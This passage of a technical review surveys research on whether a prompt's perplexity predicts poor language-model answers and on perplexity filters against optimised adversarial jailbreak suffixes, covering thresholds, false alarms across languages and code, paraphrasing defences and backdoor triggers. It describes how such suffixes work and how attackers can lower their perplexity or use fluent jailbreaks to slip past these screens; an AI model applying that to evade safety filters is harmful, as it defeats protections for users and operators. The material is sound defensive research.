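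The most consistent results came from translating single words, where the correlation between perplexity and the score of the correct answer was between −0.44 and −0.48 for OPT in all nine languages. Punctuation explains some of this correlation. Prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and also worked better, perhaps because an open quotation mark signals that a single word should follow. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlation was weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38.

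Cases like this make it useful to know which tokens account for a difference in perplexity. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes comparing a correct and an incorrect version of the same prompt, and computing how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the few tokens that make the incorrect version wrong. If most of it comes from other tokens, the correct version can have the lower perplexity for a reason unrelated to the task.

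Even the strong correlations that Gonen and colleagues found give little support for screening prompts, because the wordings they compared were all ordinary. The five most perplexing instructions for the grammar task had perplexities between 24.9 and 25.8, and the highest belonged to "Is this example correct English usage?", which no sensible threshold would flag. Each figure is also an average over 1,000 inputs, so the correlation shows which instructions work better overall, but not whether the model fails on particular improbable articles or tweets.

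Developers can make some use of the effect when choosing between drafts of an instruction. When Gonen and colleagues picked the three wordings with the lowest perplexity for each task, average accuracy was higher than with their handwritten instructions, by 1.8 percentage points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom. On AG News, though, this rule lowered Bloom's accuracy from 63.5% to 51%, despite the correlation of −0.44. Both models are also base models from 2022, without instruction tuning, and base models were more fragile in the token-splitting experiments too.

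### Nonsense prompts that work

Gonen and colleagues tested only fluent prompts that described the task, and they warned that their finding might not hold for arbitrary sequences of tokens. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) showed in *Unnatural language processing* that it does not. They compared handwritten prompts with strings found by an automated search. The task was to complete a fact, such as naming the continent where a given island lies. The machine-made strings look to a human like a jumble of words and word fragments, though some include a relevant word, such as the name of a continent.

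The 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT answered correctly 28.8% of the time with the handwritten prompts and 46.1% with the machine-made ones. The average perplexity was about 400 for the handwritten prompts and 30,300 for the machine-made ones. A smaller version gave similar results, with 29.5% and 43.4% correct. The model's predictions were also more certain after the machine-made prompts, with an entropy of 3.9 instead of 4.7.

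The model processed the high-perplexity, machine-made prompts differently from handwritten ones, though it answered them better. Kervadec and colleagues measured which of the model's internal units became active and scored the overlap between pairs of prompts from 0 to 100. Two prompts of the same kind scored between 33 and 66, while a handwritten and a machine-made prompt scored between 13 and 26. A simple classifier could tell the kinds apart from the activity in any layer.

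This result has a selection effect because the search kept strings that produced right answers, while nobody had tuned the handwritten prompts to this model in the same way. Five random tokens would almost certainly do much worse than either. The experiment shows that a prompt can get a better answer even when its perplexity is 75 times higher than normal, so high perplexity doesn't prove that the model can't use a prompt. It doesn't show that improbable prompts usually work.

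Such strings also exist for prompts other than quiz questions. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that many natural-language prompts have an unnatural counterpart that makes the model produce much the same text. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) notes that unintelligible prompts found with one model often work to some degree on others, including much larger ones. This suggests that they don't depend only on accidents of a single network.

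Such strings matter little in everyday traffic because ordinary users don't type them. They matter more for attacks, because an adversarial suffix is also such a string, and the model responds to it as the attacker intended. A filter for attacks therefore doesn't have to assume that models answer improbable prompts worse, as a filter for bad answers does.

### Unfamiliar documents and poor output

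The premise that models answer improbable prompts worse is better supported when a model trained on one narrow task receives input from outside it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied one model trained to summarize BBC news articles and another trained to translate English into French. They investigated when such a model should abstain, for instance by hiding its summary. This involves predicting separately whether the input is unlike the training data and whether the output is poor.

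The models in these experiments have one part that processes the input and another that generates the output. Only the second part predicts next tokens, so the experiments measure the perplexity of the summary or translation. A system can compute this only after generating the text, so it can't be used to screen prompts, but it is the natural way to apply the same idea to these models.

Output perplexity did badly at detecting unfamiliar articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. When Ren and colleagues mixed these with BBC articles, it separated them with an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. The model tended to give *higher* probability to its summaries of the unfamiliar articles. One common failure may help to explain this. The model's whole summary of some CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that is probably very easy to predict. Output perplexity did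 better on informal Reddit stories, which are much less like BBC news, with an AUROC of 0.91.

Their alternative used the model's internal representations. When a transformer reads a text, it computes a list of numbers for each token. Ren and colleagues averaged these lists into a single vector z and measured how far z was from the vectors of the training texts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

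Here μ is the average vector of the training texts, and Σ describes how much those texts vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in directions where they vary little. The relative distance is this distance minus the same distance computed for general web text, and it shows whether a document is closer to the model's training data or to general web text. Applied to the input, the relative distance reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 0.998 on the Reddit stories.

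Results were more mixed for the second prediction, of poor output. Human raters scored the summaries, and an automatic measure scored the translations. The next table shows how well each signal ranked the outputs by quality, measured by rank correlation (Kendall's τ). Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.3 means that the signal puts 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Signal | Summaries, familiar input | Summaries, all input | Translations, familiar input | Translations, all input |
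|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Both combined | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

On familiar input, perplexity was a modest guide to output quality and distance was nearly useless, which makes sense because the distances of familiar texts hardly differ meaningfully. When the mixture included unfamiliar documents, distance became the better guide for summaries because it picked out the documents on which the model tended to fail. Perplexity was much less useful on the unfamiliar documents themselves, and its correlation with human ratings was only 0.07 on summaries of chat conversations. For translations, perplexity remained the better guide.

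Ren and colleagues then simulated abstention by discarding the worst-scoring outputs and measuring the quality of the rest. The combined score gave the best results at almost every abstention rate in both tasks. For translation, distance alone beat perplexity alone only when the system discarded more than about 65% of its outputs, a rate few operators would accept.

### Better detectors of unfamiliar input

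*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between perplexity and internal representations than earlier comparisons did, at least for summaries. It notes that averaging a document's token vectors can hide what is unusual about it, much as averaging surprisal hides a short garbled stretch in a long prompt. In its toy example, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no method that uses only the average can tell them apart. AP-OOD instead uses weighted averages, with weights learned from familiar texts, so a few informative tokens can dominate the score.

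They tested it on the same kind of summarizing model. Averaged over four collections of unfamiliar documents, output perplexity had an AUROC of 0.64, while AP-OOD, applied to the input, had 0.99. At a threshold that flags 5% of the familiar documents, output perplexity caught 37% of the unfamiliar ones and AP-OOD caught 95%. Output entropy did better than output perplexity, with an AUROC of 0.79, but worse than the methods based on representations.

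In translation, by contrast, output perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.72, ahead of the plain Mahalanobis distance and not far behind AP-OOD's best result of 0.77. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how many good outputs each task allows. A sentence has only a few good translations, so a model that spreads its probability widely probably can't translate it well, whereas a document has many good summaries, and a summary can be improbable just because the model had several equally good ways to phrase it.

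The explanation is plausible but can't be complete. Ren and colleagues also trained an English–French model and tested it on several of the same collections, but perplexity failed. Its AUROC was 0.34 on texts about information technology and 0.36 on film subtitles, whereas Hofmann and colleagues got 0.91 on both. The two papers used the same task but different models, the earlier one trained for two million steps and the later one for 100,000. Whether or not that difference is the cause, an operator can't assume that perplexity will work on a task because it worked for another model.

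None of the methods worked well on translation at a practical threshold. When the methods were set to flag 5% of familiar sentences, AP-OOD caught 30% of unfamiliar ones at best, and perplexity caught 23%. AP-OOD detects only unfamiliar input, and its tests don't measure the quality of the resulting summaries or translations. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that extending such detectors to general chat models is harder, because developers often keep the training data secret and it covers so much that it is difficult to say what counts as unfamiliar.

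### Which failures a prompt's score can predict

None of these studies scored individual prompts to a current chat assistant and then graded each answer, which is the test an operator would most want. The indirect evidence suggests that a low score is most informative when the answer depends on remembering something rare, such as a fact about an obscure person, and when a specialised model receives text from outside its specialty. Even then, the perplexity of the whole prompt is a crude measure, because only a few tokens are informative in the first case, and the model's internal representations are usually more informative in the second. When the prompt contains everything the model needs, the prompt's probability has so far predicted little about the answer.

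An operator whose only aim is to avoid bad answers therefore has little reason to reject a prompt for its score alone. It would usually be better to let the model answer and then judge the result, because the answer's own probabilities are then available, and Ren and colleagues found them somewhat useful. This requires generating one more answer, but a wrong rejection denies the user an answer that may well have been right.

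## The first perplexity filters against adversarial suffixes

A prompt's probability is more promising for stopping attacks than for avoiding bad answers. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automated method for finding adversarial suffixes. Suffixes found using open models also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Two months later, Jain and colleagues tested whether perplexity could detect these suffixes.

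### Why the suffixes are improbable

Nothing in the search favours readable text, and nearly all possible strings are unreadable. The suffixes in these experiments were 20 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of that length. If ordinary text has a perplexity of 20, which means roughly 20 plausible options at each position, only about 10²⁶ of those strings, or one in 10⁶⁴, read like ordinary text. A search that ignores fluency will therefore almost never end on one of them.

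The search picks each token for its effect on the answer, not for its fit with the token before it, though it may keep a few words that relate to the request, as the machine-made quiz prompts in the previous section sometimes did. Perplexity rises when text isn't fluent, breaks grammar rules or doesn't follow from what came before, and a typical suffix does all three. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites Alon and Kamfonas's finding that nearly 90% of strings from this search had a perplexity above 1,000.

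### The two filters

The plain filter flags a prompt if its mean surprisal, the logarithm of its perplexity, exceeds a threshold.

The windowed filter computes the same average for each consecutive block of ten tokens and compares the highest average with its own threshold. Jain and colleagues tried window lengths from 2 to 20 tokens and found that ten worked best on average.

They set the thresholds by running both filters on AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests in plain English, with no suffixes added. The plain filter's threshold was the highest average of any request, and the windowed filter's was the highest average of any block in any request. Each of the five models they were defending scored its own prompts, so they set thresholds separately for each model. No AdvBench request can exceed a threshold set this way, so the reported result that all of them pass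 was guaranteed.

Letting plain harmful requests through makes sense only if the model refuses them by itself. Vicuna, one of the five models, complied with about 5% of them, but Guanaco complied with 31% and Falcon with 78%. Falcon complied slightly less often (70%) when the requests had suffixes, so a filter that caught every suffix would not have protected it.

The rule also assumes that ordinary prompts are worded much like AdvBench requests. If both came from the same source, a new prompt would be as likely as any AdvBench request to have the highest score. With more than 100 requests, a new prompt would have less than a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. But real users also paste in code, lists and names, which AdvBench's short English requests for harmful help seldom contain.

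A maximum also depends on a single example, so one oddly worded request can raise the threshold for every later prompt. Enlarging the sample can raise the threshold but never lower it. A threshold that 1% of the sample exceeds is less sensitive to one strange request.

### Results on five models

All five were small open chat models from 2023, with six or seven billion parameters each. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, so the success rates may include some useless answers. They measured false alarms on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models.

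| Model | Attack success without a filter | Suffixed prompts passed, plain | Suffixed prompts passed, windowed | Ordinary prompts flagged, plain | Ordinary prompts flagged, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 16% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| MPT-7B | 12% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 7% |

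The filters caught nearly every suffixed prompt. On average, the plain filter flagged 6% of the ordinary AlpacaEval instructions and the windowed filter 9%. Both rates are far above the 1% expected if those instructions resembled AdvBench requests.

The two filters did equally well on suffixes partly because the prompts were short. Suppose a request has 15 tokens with a perplexity of 20, and the suffix has 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of about 700, which is easy to detect. If the same suffix follows 480 tokens of ordinary text, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 26, while that of the worst window is still about 10,000. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the plain filter would do on long prompts, where the windowed filter should have a large advantage.

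The windowed filter flagged nearly three times as many ordinary instructions as the plain one on Guanaco, but slightly fewer on ChatGLM and MPT. This can happen because each filter's threshold is set by its own maximum over the AdvBench requests. If one request contains a very unusual block, the windowed threshold is high and few ordinary prompts exceed it.

Each filter had only one threshold per model. If most suffixes scored far above it, a higher threshold might have caught nearly as many of them while flagging fewer ordinary instructions. The published pass rates don't show how far the threshold could have been raised before the filter missed many more suffixes.

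Attackers had already defeated the published detectors of manipulated images, so it was reasonable to expect them to defeat text filters too. Jain and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about the filter can lower a suffix's perplexity, but that the suffix then succeeds less often in making the model comply. They considered a filter worthwhile even if it can be beaten, because the search for a suffix already took 513,000 model evaluations and a defence that multiplies that number will deter some attackers. They also warned that search methods might improve quickly.

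### Later comparisons

Later tests that included more kinds of attack were less favourable. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences against 19 attacks on 49 models. Every defence lowered the attacks' average success rate. The perplexity filter preserved the quality of ordinary answers well but gave weaker protection than the other defences the paper discusses. The mix of attacks put it at a disadvantage, because perplexity filters have little chance against readable text. Shen and colleagues class only a few of the 19 attacks as products of optimisation, and many of the rest are readable. In Pratap and colleagues' audit, Alon and Kamfonas's version of the filter flagged none of 3,000 test records of fluent attacks.

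A perplexity filter's overall rank in such a comparison therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers include. The filter's recall on optimised suffixes is more useful to an operator who already has another defence against readable attacks.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed" and wrote that dropping about one in ten ordinary queries would be "untenable". In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks. If the windowed filter catches all of them, it also flags about 8,900 ordinary prompts at its average false-positive rate, so only about one flag in 90 is correct. The operator therefore has to handle flagged prompts in a way that ordinary users can tolerate, since they wrote about 89 of every 90.

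One defense is to paraphrase the prompt and have the model answer the paraphrase. A good paraphrase keeps the request but not the exact tokens of the suffix, so the model receives a plain harmful request, which it can refuse. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase suffixed prompts, with a limit of 100 tokens, and measured how often three models complied.

| Model | Suffix, original prompt | Suffix, paraphrased prompt | No suffix |
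|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect, but it did little to protect Alpaca, which complied with most harmful requests even without a suffix. Alpaca's compliance rate fell below its no-suffix rate because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. An attack therefore has to get past the safety training of two models. Even so, an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can design an attack that still works after paraphrasing.

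Paraphrasing makes answers to ordinary prompts worse. When Jain and colleagues paraphrased every AlpacaEval instruction, performance dropped by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The researchers expected a larger drop for prompts that contain worked examples. A 100-token limit would also ruin any prompt that includes a long document.

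They therefore recommended combining the two defences by paraphrasing only flagged prompts. If the filter flags 9% of ordinary prompts and paraphrasing lowers answer quality by 10%, the average loss over all traffic is about 1%. The true loss could be larger, because ordinary prompts with high perplexity probably include many that are hard to paraphrase, such as code or lists of part numbers. Shen and colleagues, who used Llama-3.1-8B to paraphrase, also judged paraphrasing a practical middle ground. Some stronger defences in their comparison lowered answer quality by up to 25%, and some used up to five times as many tokens.

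A milder treatment keeps the text and changes only how the tokenizer splits it. Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the tokenizer's merges at random, which broke many tokens into smaller ones. Attack success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, a much smaller reduction than with paraphrasing. On Falcon, attack success rose from 70% to 78%. Random splitting also made Vicuna comply with 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%. Vicuna's answers to ordinary instructions got worse, beating those of an older OpenAI model 48% of the time, down from 54%. The method has little advantage over paraphrasing except that it doesn't require a second model.

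An operator can also send flagged prompts to a stronger check, such as a guard model. At the rates above, the guard model would examine about 9% of ordinary traffic, and most users whose prompts the filter wrongly flagged would notice only a short delay. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) examines a similar setup, with an entropy-based screen in front of LLaMA Guard, Meta's guard model. It weighs detection and false alarms against how often the guard model has to run.

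In this arrangement, the guard model never receives the attacks that the filter misses, so it can correct false alarms but can't raise recall above the filter's. Even a perfect guard model placed behind the filter in Pratap and colleagues' audit would have stopped none of the fluent attacks. An operator who expects fluent attacks has to run the guard model on all prompts and treat high perplexity as additional evidence, so the filter no longer reduces the number of guard calls.

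Flags can also be counted by account. Jain and colleagues suggested using them in a wider moderation effort to identify malicious users, which requires no decision about any single prompt. If a user sends 20 ordinary prompts, each with an independent 9% chance of being flagged, the chance of ten or more flags is about three in a million, so an account with that many would be worth reviewing.

Real flags aren't independent, though. Someone who writes in a language that the scoring model predicts poorly, or who pastes in code all day, could have ten out of 20 prompts flagged without doing anything wrong. A moderator should read some of the flagged prompts before acting against an account. A person can usually recognise the gibberish in an optimised suffix at a glance.

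## Ordinary prompts that score as improbable

A perplexity filter flags some kinds of ordinary prompts far more often than others. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts with GPT-2 to find out which kinds. For comparison, they scored 1,407 attack prompts from an automated search and 79 jailbreaks, which people wrote by hand to get around a model's safety training.

The ordinary prompts came from seven collections, but one set of instructions supplied two thirds of them. The rest were reasoning exercises, passages of text with or without a question, requests about Python code, and about 7,000 messages that people sent to GPT-4.

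Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had perplexities above 1,000. The rest scored above 200, except for a few that still contained only the search's starting string, which scored below 18 and didn't work as attacks. But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, so any threshold low enough to catch the attacks would flag those prompts too.

The high scores on ordinary prompts came from single words and short phrases in conversations, particularly those with code, mathematics, misspelled English, unusual symbols or words from another language.

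### Short messages

A short message can get an extreme score by chance, because an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. If the surprisals of n tokens are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their mean has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The mean for a four-token message therefore has five times the standard deviation of the mean for a 100-token message. A two-token message whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 has a perplexity of 1,000.

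To see how quickly the risk falls with length, suppose that surprisal averages 3 nats (a perplexity of about 20) and follows an exponential distribution, in which larger values are rarer.

| Scored tokens in an ordinary message | Chance of a perplexity above 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.08% |
| 20 | 0.0005% |

Real surprisals aren't independent. A prompt in a language the scoring model was barely trained on can be improbable from start to finish, so long prompts exceed the threshold more often than the table suggests.

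Short messages also have a higher perplexity on average, since most of their tokens have little text before them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used a large version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles. Perplexity varied widely for texts shorter than 25 tokens, mostly between 100 and 1,000, and was fairly stable for those longer than 100 tokens. All the texts were well written, so a threshold of 400 would have wrongly flagged many short sentences.

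One of their examples is a pair of sentences about the emperor Nero. Separately, the first has a perplexity of 77 and the second has 188, but together they have a perplexity of only 61. If the first sentence contributes the same surprisal in both cases, the second has a perplexity of roughly 40 when it follows the first. Its wording is the same, but the model can now use the first sentence to predict it.

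Length can also make text containing nonsense score as more probable. In a Chinese example from *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long string of nonsense words before a short sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.2 to 5.9.

Single-token messages are the extreme case. Alon and Kamfonas got no score for 33 different messages in the GPT-4 conversations, including "yes", "continue", "thanks" and "433", because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from. They point out that such messages make sense in a conversation. An operator can supply that context by scoring each message given the earlier turns, which should make a "yes" after a question quite probable. But the average still covers only a token or two, so an unexpected short reply can score very high.

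### Code, numbers and careless typing

GPT-2 often assigns low probability to ordinary code, probably because its training data contained so little code. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates from the tokenizers themselves that code made up 0.7% of the data used to train GPT-2's tokenizer and 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's. A model's training data can differ from its tokenizer's, but the increase is large enough to suggest that a newer scoring model would flag much less code.

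Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) still lists code, web addresses and mathematics as content that may cause false alarms, and notes that one threshold may not suit every topic.

The score of a prompt that contains numbers depends partly on the tokenizer. An arbitrary three-digit number is one of a thousand possibilities. If the tokenizer makes it a single token, that token has a probability of about 0.001 and a perplexity of 1,000. If each digit is a separate token with a probability of 0.1, the total surprisal is the same, but the perplexity is only 10. A short prompt full of arbitrary numbers could therefore exceed a threshold of 400 with one tokenizer and fall well below it with another.

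An uncommon misspelling can break a familiar word into fragments that seldom occur together, producing several improbable tokens. Leaving out a single full stop can also raise perplexity. When Wang and colleagues removed the last punctuation mark from each Wikipedia text, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280, and when they removed all punctuation, it rose to 690. The scores varied so widely that a few extreme texts may account for much of these increases.

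Leaving out the final full stop can raise a message's perplexity, because a full stop is usually easy to predict at the end of a sentence and so lowers the average surprisal. If a message has four words with a surprisal of 5 nats each and a full stop with 0.5, its perplexity is 60 with the full stop and 148 without it. Many people leave the full stop out of short chat messages, which are already the most likely to have high perplexity.

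Detectors that don't use perplexity can have very different false alarms. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests HERALD, a detector that follows how a prompt's representation changes through a model's layers. With each of four models, HERALD flagged none of the code prompts or school mathematics problems in the test, but it flagged between 3% and 6% of the plain instructions in the Alpaca collection. An operator who reviewed only prompts that both kinds of detector flag would probably see fewer false alarms, but would also miss any attack that either detector missed.

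### Languages and scripts

Tokenizers split some languages into far more tokens than others. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that GPT-2's tokenizer needs about 19 times as many tokens for sentences in Shan, a language of Myanmar, as for the same sentences in English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured the same ratio for Indian languages, using 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The table covers four of these languages and three tokenizers, the last from Sarvam, a company that builds models for Indian languages.

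| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Malayalam | 8.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |

With GPT-4's tokenizer, a token of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, averages about one character. Text split into such small pieces can have a surprisingly low perplexity. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) scored the same sentences in English, Chinese, Russian and Arabic with GPT-2, a model trained on English. The Russian version had the lowest perplexity of the four, although GPT-2 plainly handles Russian poorly. Given pairs of sentences, it picked the grammatical one 97% of the time in English but only 43% of the time in Russian, where guessing would give 50%.

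Splitting text into small pieces raises the total surprisal but also increases the number of tokens it is averaged over. A Russian letter takes two bytes in the usual encoding, and the first byte has only two possible values. When the tokenizer makes each byte a token, about half the tokens are therefore easy to predict. For example, if an English sentence has 30 tokens and a total surprisal of 90 nats, its perplexity is about 20. If its Russian translation has 120 tokens and a total surprisal of 240 nats, its perplexity is only about 7, even though the sentence as a whole is far harder for the model to predict.

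Historical spelling also shows that text split into more tokens isn't necessarily much harder to predict. Levchenko (2026), in *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, compared old texts with modernised versions of the same sentences. Old spelling raised the number of tokens by about 28% for seventeenth-century Italian and by 25% to 36% for eighteenth-century Russian, depending on the tokenizer. The old Italian had on average 2.4 times the perplexity of the modern version, but the old Russian had only 1.25 times. The Italian ratio is probably too high, because GPT-5-mini wrote the modern Italian, which may have made it unusually easy to predict.

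Levchenko also found that a short introduction, such as "Italian text from 1687", lowered the perplexity of the old texts by about 60%. A historian who writes "Translate this letter from 1687" before pasting the letter gives the model the same kind of hint, provided the screen scores the whole prompt in one pass.

These results make it hard to choose one threshold for all languages. A threshold fitted to English may flag many ordinary prompts in one language and hardly any text, valid or garbled, in another. NVIDIA's guardrail software scores prompts with a large version of GPT-2. Its documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, warns that the screens are for English only and will produce significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code, but gives no rates for either.

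Dividing the surprisal by something other than the number of tokens doesn't solve the problem. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) credits Mielke (2019) with the principle that a score is comparable across ways of splitting text only if its denominator doesn't depend on the splitting. Bytes and characters meet this condition, but a sentence needs more bytes in some scripts than in others, and far fewer characters in Chinese than in English. *Apples to Apples?* concludes that, of the six measures it compares, only the total surprisal of translations of the same text is suitable. That measure works for evaluating a model, but a user's prompt doesn't come with an English translation.

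The more practical solution is a separate threshold for each language, set from benign prompts in that language. The system then has to identify the language, which is difficult when a message has only two or three words. Many people in India also type Hindi in Latin letters with English words mixed in. Arimbur and colleagues found that this mixed text needs only about 1.3 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer. A threshold fitted to Hindi in Devanagari would be of little use for such text.

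### Adding length to the score

Alon and Kamfonas dealt with short messages by giving a classifier each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees that test whether perplexity or length is above some value. The classifier can therefore apply a different perplexity threshold at each length.

Prompt length helps distinguish ordinary prompts from suffix attacks. Many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were just a few tokens long, but a suffix attack is never very short because it contains a complete request as well as the suffix. A perplexity of 5,000 is therefore strong evidence of an attack in a 50-token message but not in a three-token one.

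They trained the classifier on one part of the data, tuned its threshold on a second and tested it on a third. To compare it with plain thresholds, they used the F2 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

In terms of counts, this equals 5C / (5C + 4M + A), where C is the number of attacks caught, M the number missed and A the number of false alarms. A missed attack weighs as much as four false alarms. A perfect screen scores 100%.

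| Screen | F2, all attacks | F2, without handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 genuine suffix attacks in the test set and missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks. According to the paper's text, every miss was a handwritten prompt, but its table also lists four machine-generated ones. Prompt length can't help the classifier detect the jailbreaks because ordinary prompts of the same length have similar perplexities.

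Judging by the F2 scores and the sizes of the test sets, a threshold of 400 flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts and a threshold of 1,000 about 0.2%, while the classifier flagged only about one prompt out of 26,000. The threshold of 1,000 caught roughly 93% of the suffix attacks, which is quite good for such a simple rule. Its false-positive rate was far below the 6% that Jain and colleagues' plain filter averaged on AlpacaEval, though they used different scoring models and thresholds.

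### Whether the length rule carries over

The classifier's result depends on ordinary prompts rarely being both long and improbable. Such prompts were rare in the seven collections, which consist mostly of English instructions and passages. On a service where people paste in error logs, tables of part numbers or long texts in a language that GPT-2 predicts poorly, many ordinary prompts could be both long and improbable, like the attacks the classifier was trained on, and it would flag them.

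All the machine-generated attacks also came from one search method and one set of short requests. Adding the same suffix to the end of a long document would produce a much longer prompt with much lower average perplexity, and the classifier was not trained on any such attacks. An operator would have to retrain it on their own traffic, with attacks attached to prompts of every length their users send.

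NVIDIA offers a rule that uses length in the opposite way. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79, so it flags long prompts that are easy to predict. This suits handwritten jailbreaks, which are often long and fluent. On NVIDIA's own data, which mixes several kinds of jailbreak, the rule caught 31% of the jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of the other prompts. Some of those false alarms were labelling errors in the data, but many were long instructions like those developers write to set up a chatbot.

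The two rules conflict because they are designed to detect different attacks. A higher perplexity makes Alon and Kamfonas's classifier more likely to flag a long prompt and NVIDIA's rule less likely to. An operator could run both, but would then get the false alarms of both.

A second NVIDIA screen handles length more simply. It ignores inputs of 20 words or fewer, which avoids false flags on the shortest messages, and scores the beginning and end of longer ones separately. It flagged 0.04% of the ordinary prompts in NVIDIA's data and caught 49 of 50 suffix attacks. The attack result is weak evidence of how well the screen would catch new attacks, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50.

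### How many flags are attacks

Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and flags 7% of benign prompts would catch 99 attacks and flag 6,993 benign prompts, so only about 1.4% of its flags would be attacks.

In general, if a share p of prompts are attacks, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate]

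Suppose attacks are rare and recall is near 100%. If the false-positive rate equals the share of prompts that are attacks, which is 0.1% in this example, about half the flags are correct. The next table applies the formula to the screens above and to NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, a trained classifier. NVIDIA reports a false-positive rate of 0.42% and a recall of about 96% for this classifier.

| Screen | Attacks caught, of 100 | Benign prompts flagged, of 99,900 | Flags that are attacks |
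|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the example | 99 | 6,993 | 1.4% |
| NemoGuard JailbreakDetect | 96 | 420 | 19% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 93 | 200 | 32% |
| NVIDIA's prefix and suffix screen | 98 | 40 | 71% |
| Perplexity and length | 99 | 4 | 96% |

The table can't be used to rank the screens, because each set of rates comes from a different collection of prompts. The figures in the last three rows are calculated as if every attack were an optimised suffix. If half the attacks were handwritten jailbreaks, these screens would catch only about half as many. The figure for perplexity and length is the least certain, since it is based on about one false alarm.

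F2 also depends on how common attacks are, so a score from a test set doesn't apply to traffic with a different share of attacks. In Alon and Kamfonas's test, about 1.4% of the prompts were real attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, all of them suffix attacks, the plain threshold of 1,000 would have an F2 of about 67% instead of 92%, with no change in its recall or false-positive rate.

An average false-positive rate can also hide how unevenly false alarms are distributed. Suppose the filter flags 30% of benign prompts in one language and 0.2% of all other benign prompts. If that language accounts for 5% of benign prompts, the overall rate is 1.7%, which might look acceptable, but users of that language receive 89% of the false alarms. An operator can detect this only by measuring the rate separately for each language and kind of content.

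## Finding the improbable part of a prompt

The perplexity of a whole prompt doesn't show which tokens raised it. Windowed perplexity narrows the search to a block of about ten tokens, but a block can start partway through a request or end partway through a suffix. Several methods try to find the exact words or tokens, so that an operator can inspect or remove them and keep the rest of the prompt.

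### Deleting one word at a time

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to protect text classifiers against backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with a model's training. The model then works normally on most text but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the text contains a trigger, such as a particular meaningless word. The model's users don't know the trigger, but they may still be able to find it, because a meaningless word in the middle of a sentence is usually improbable.

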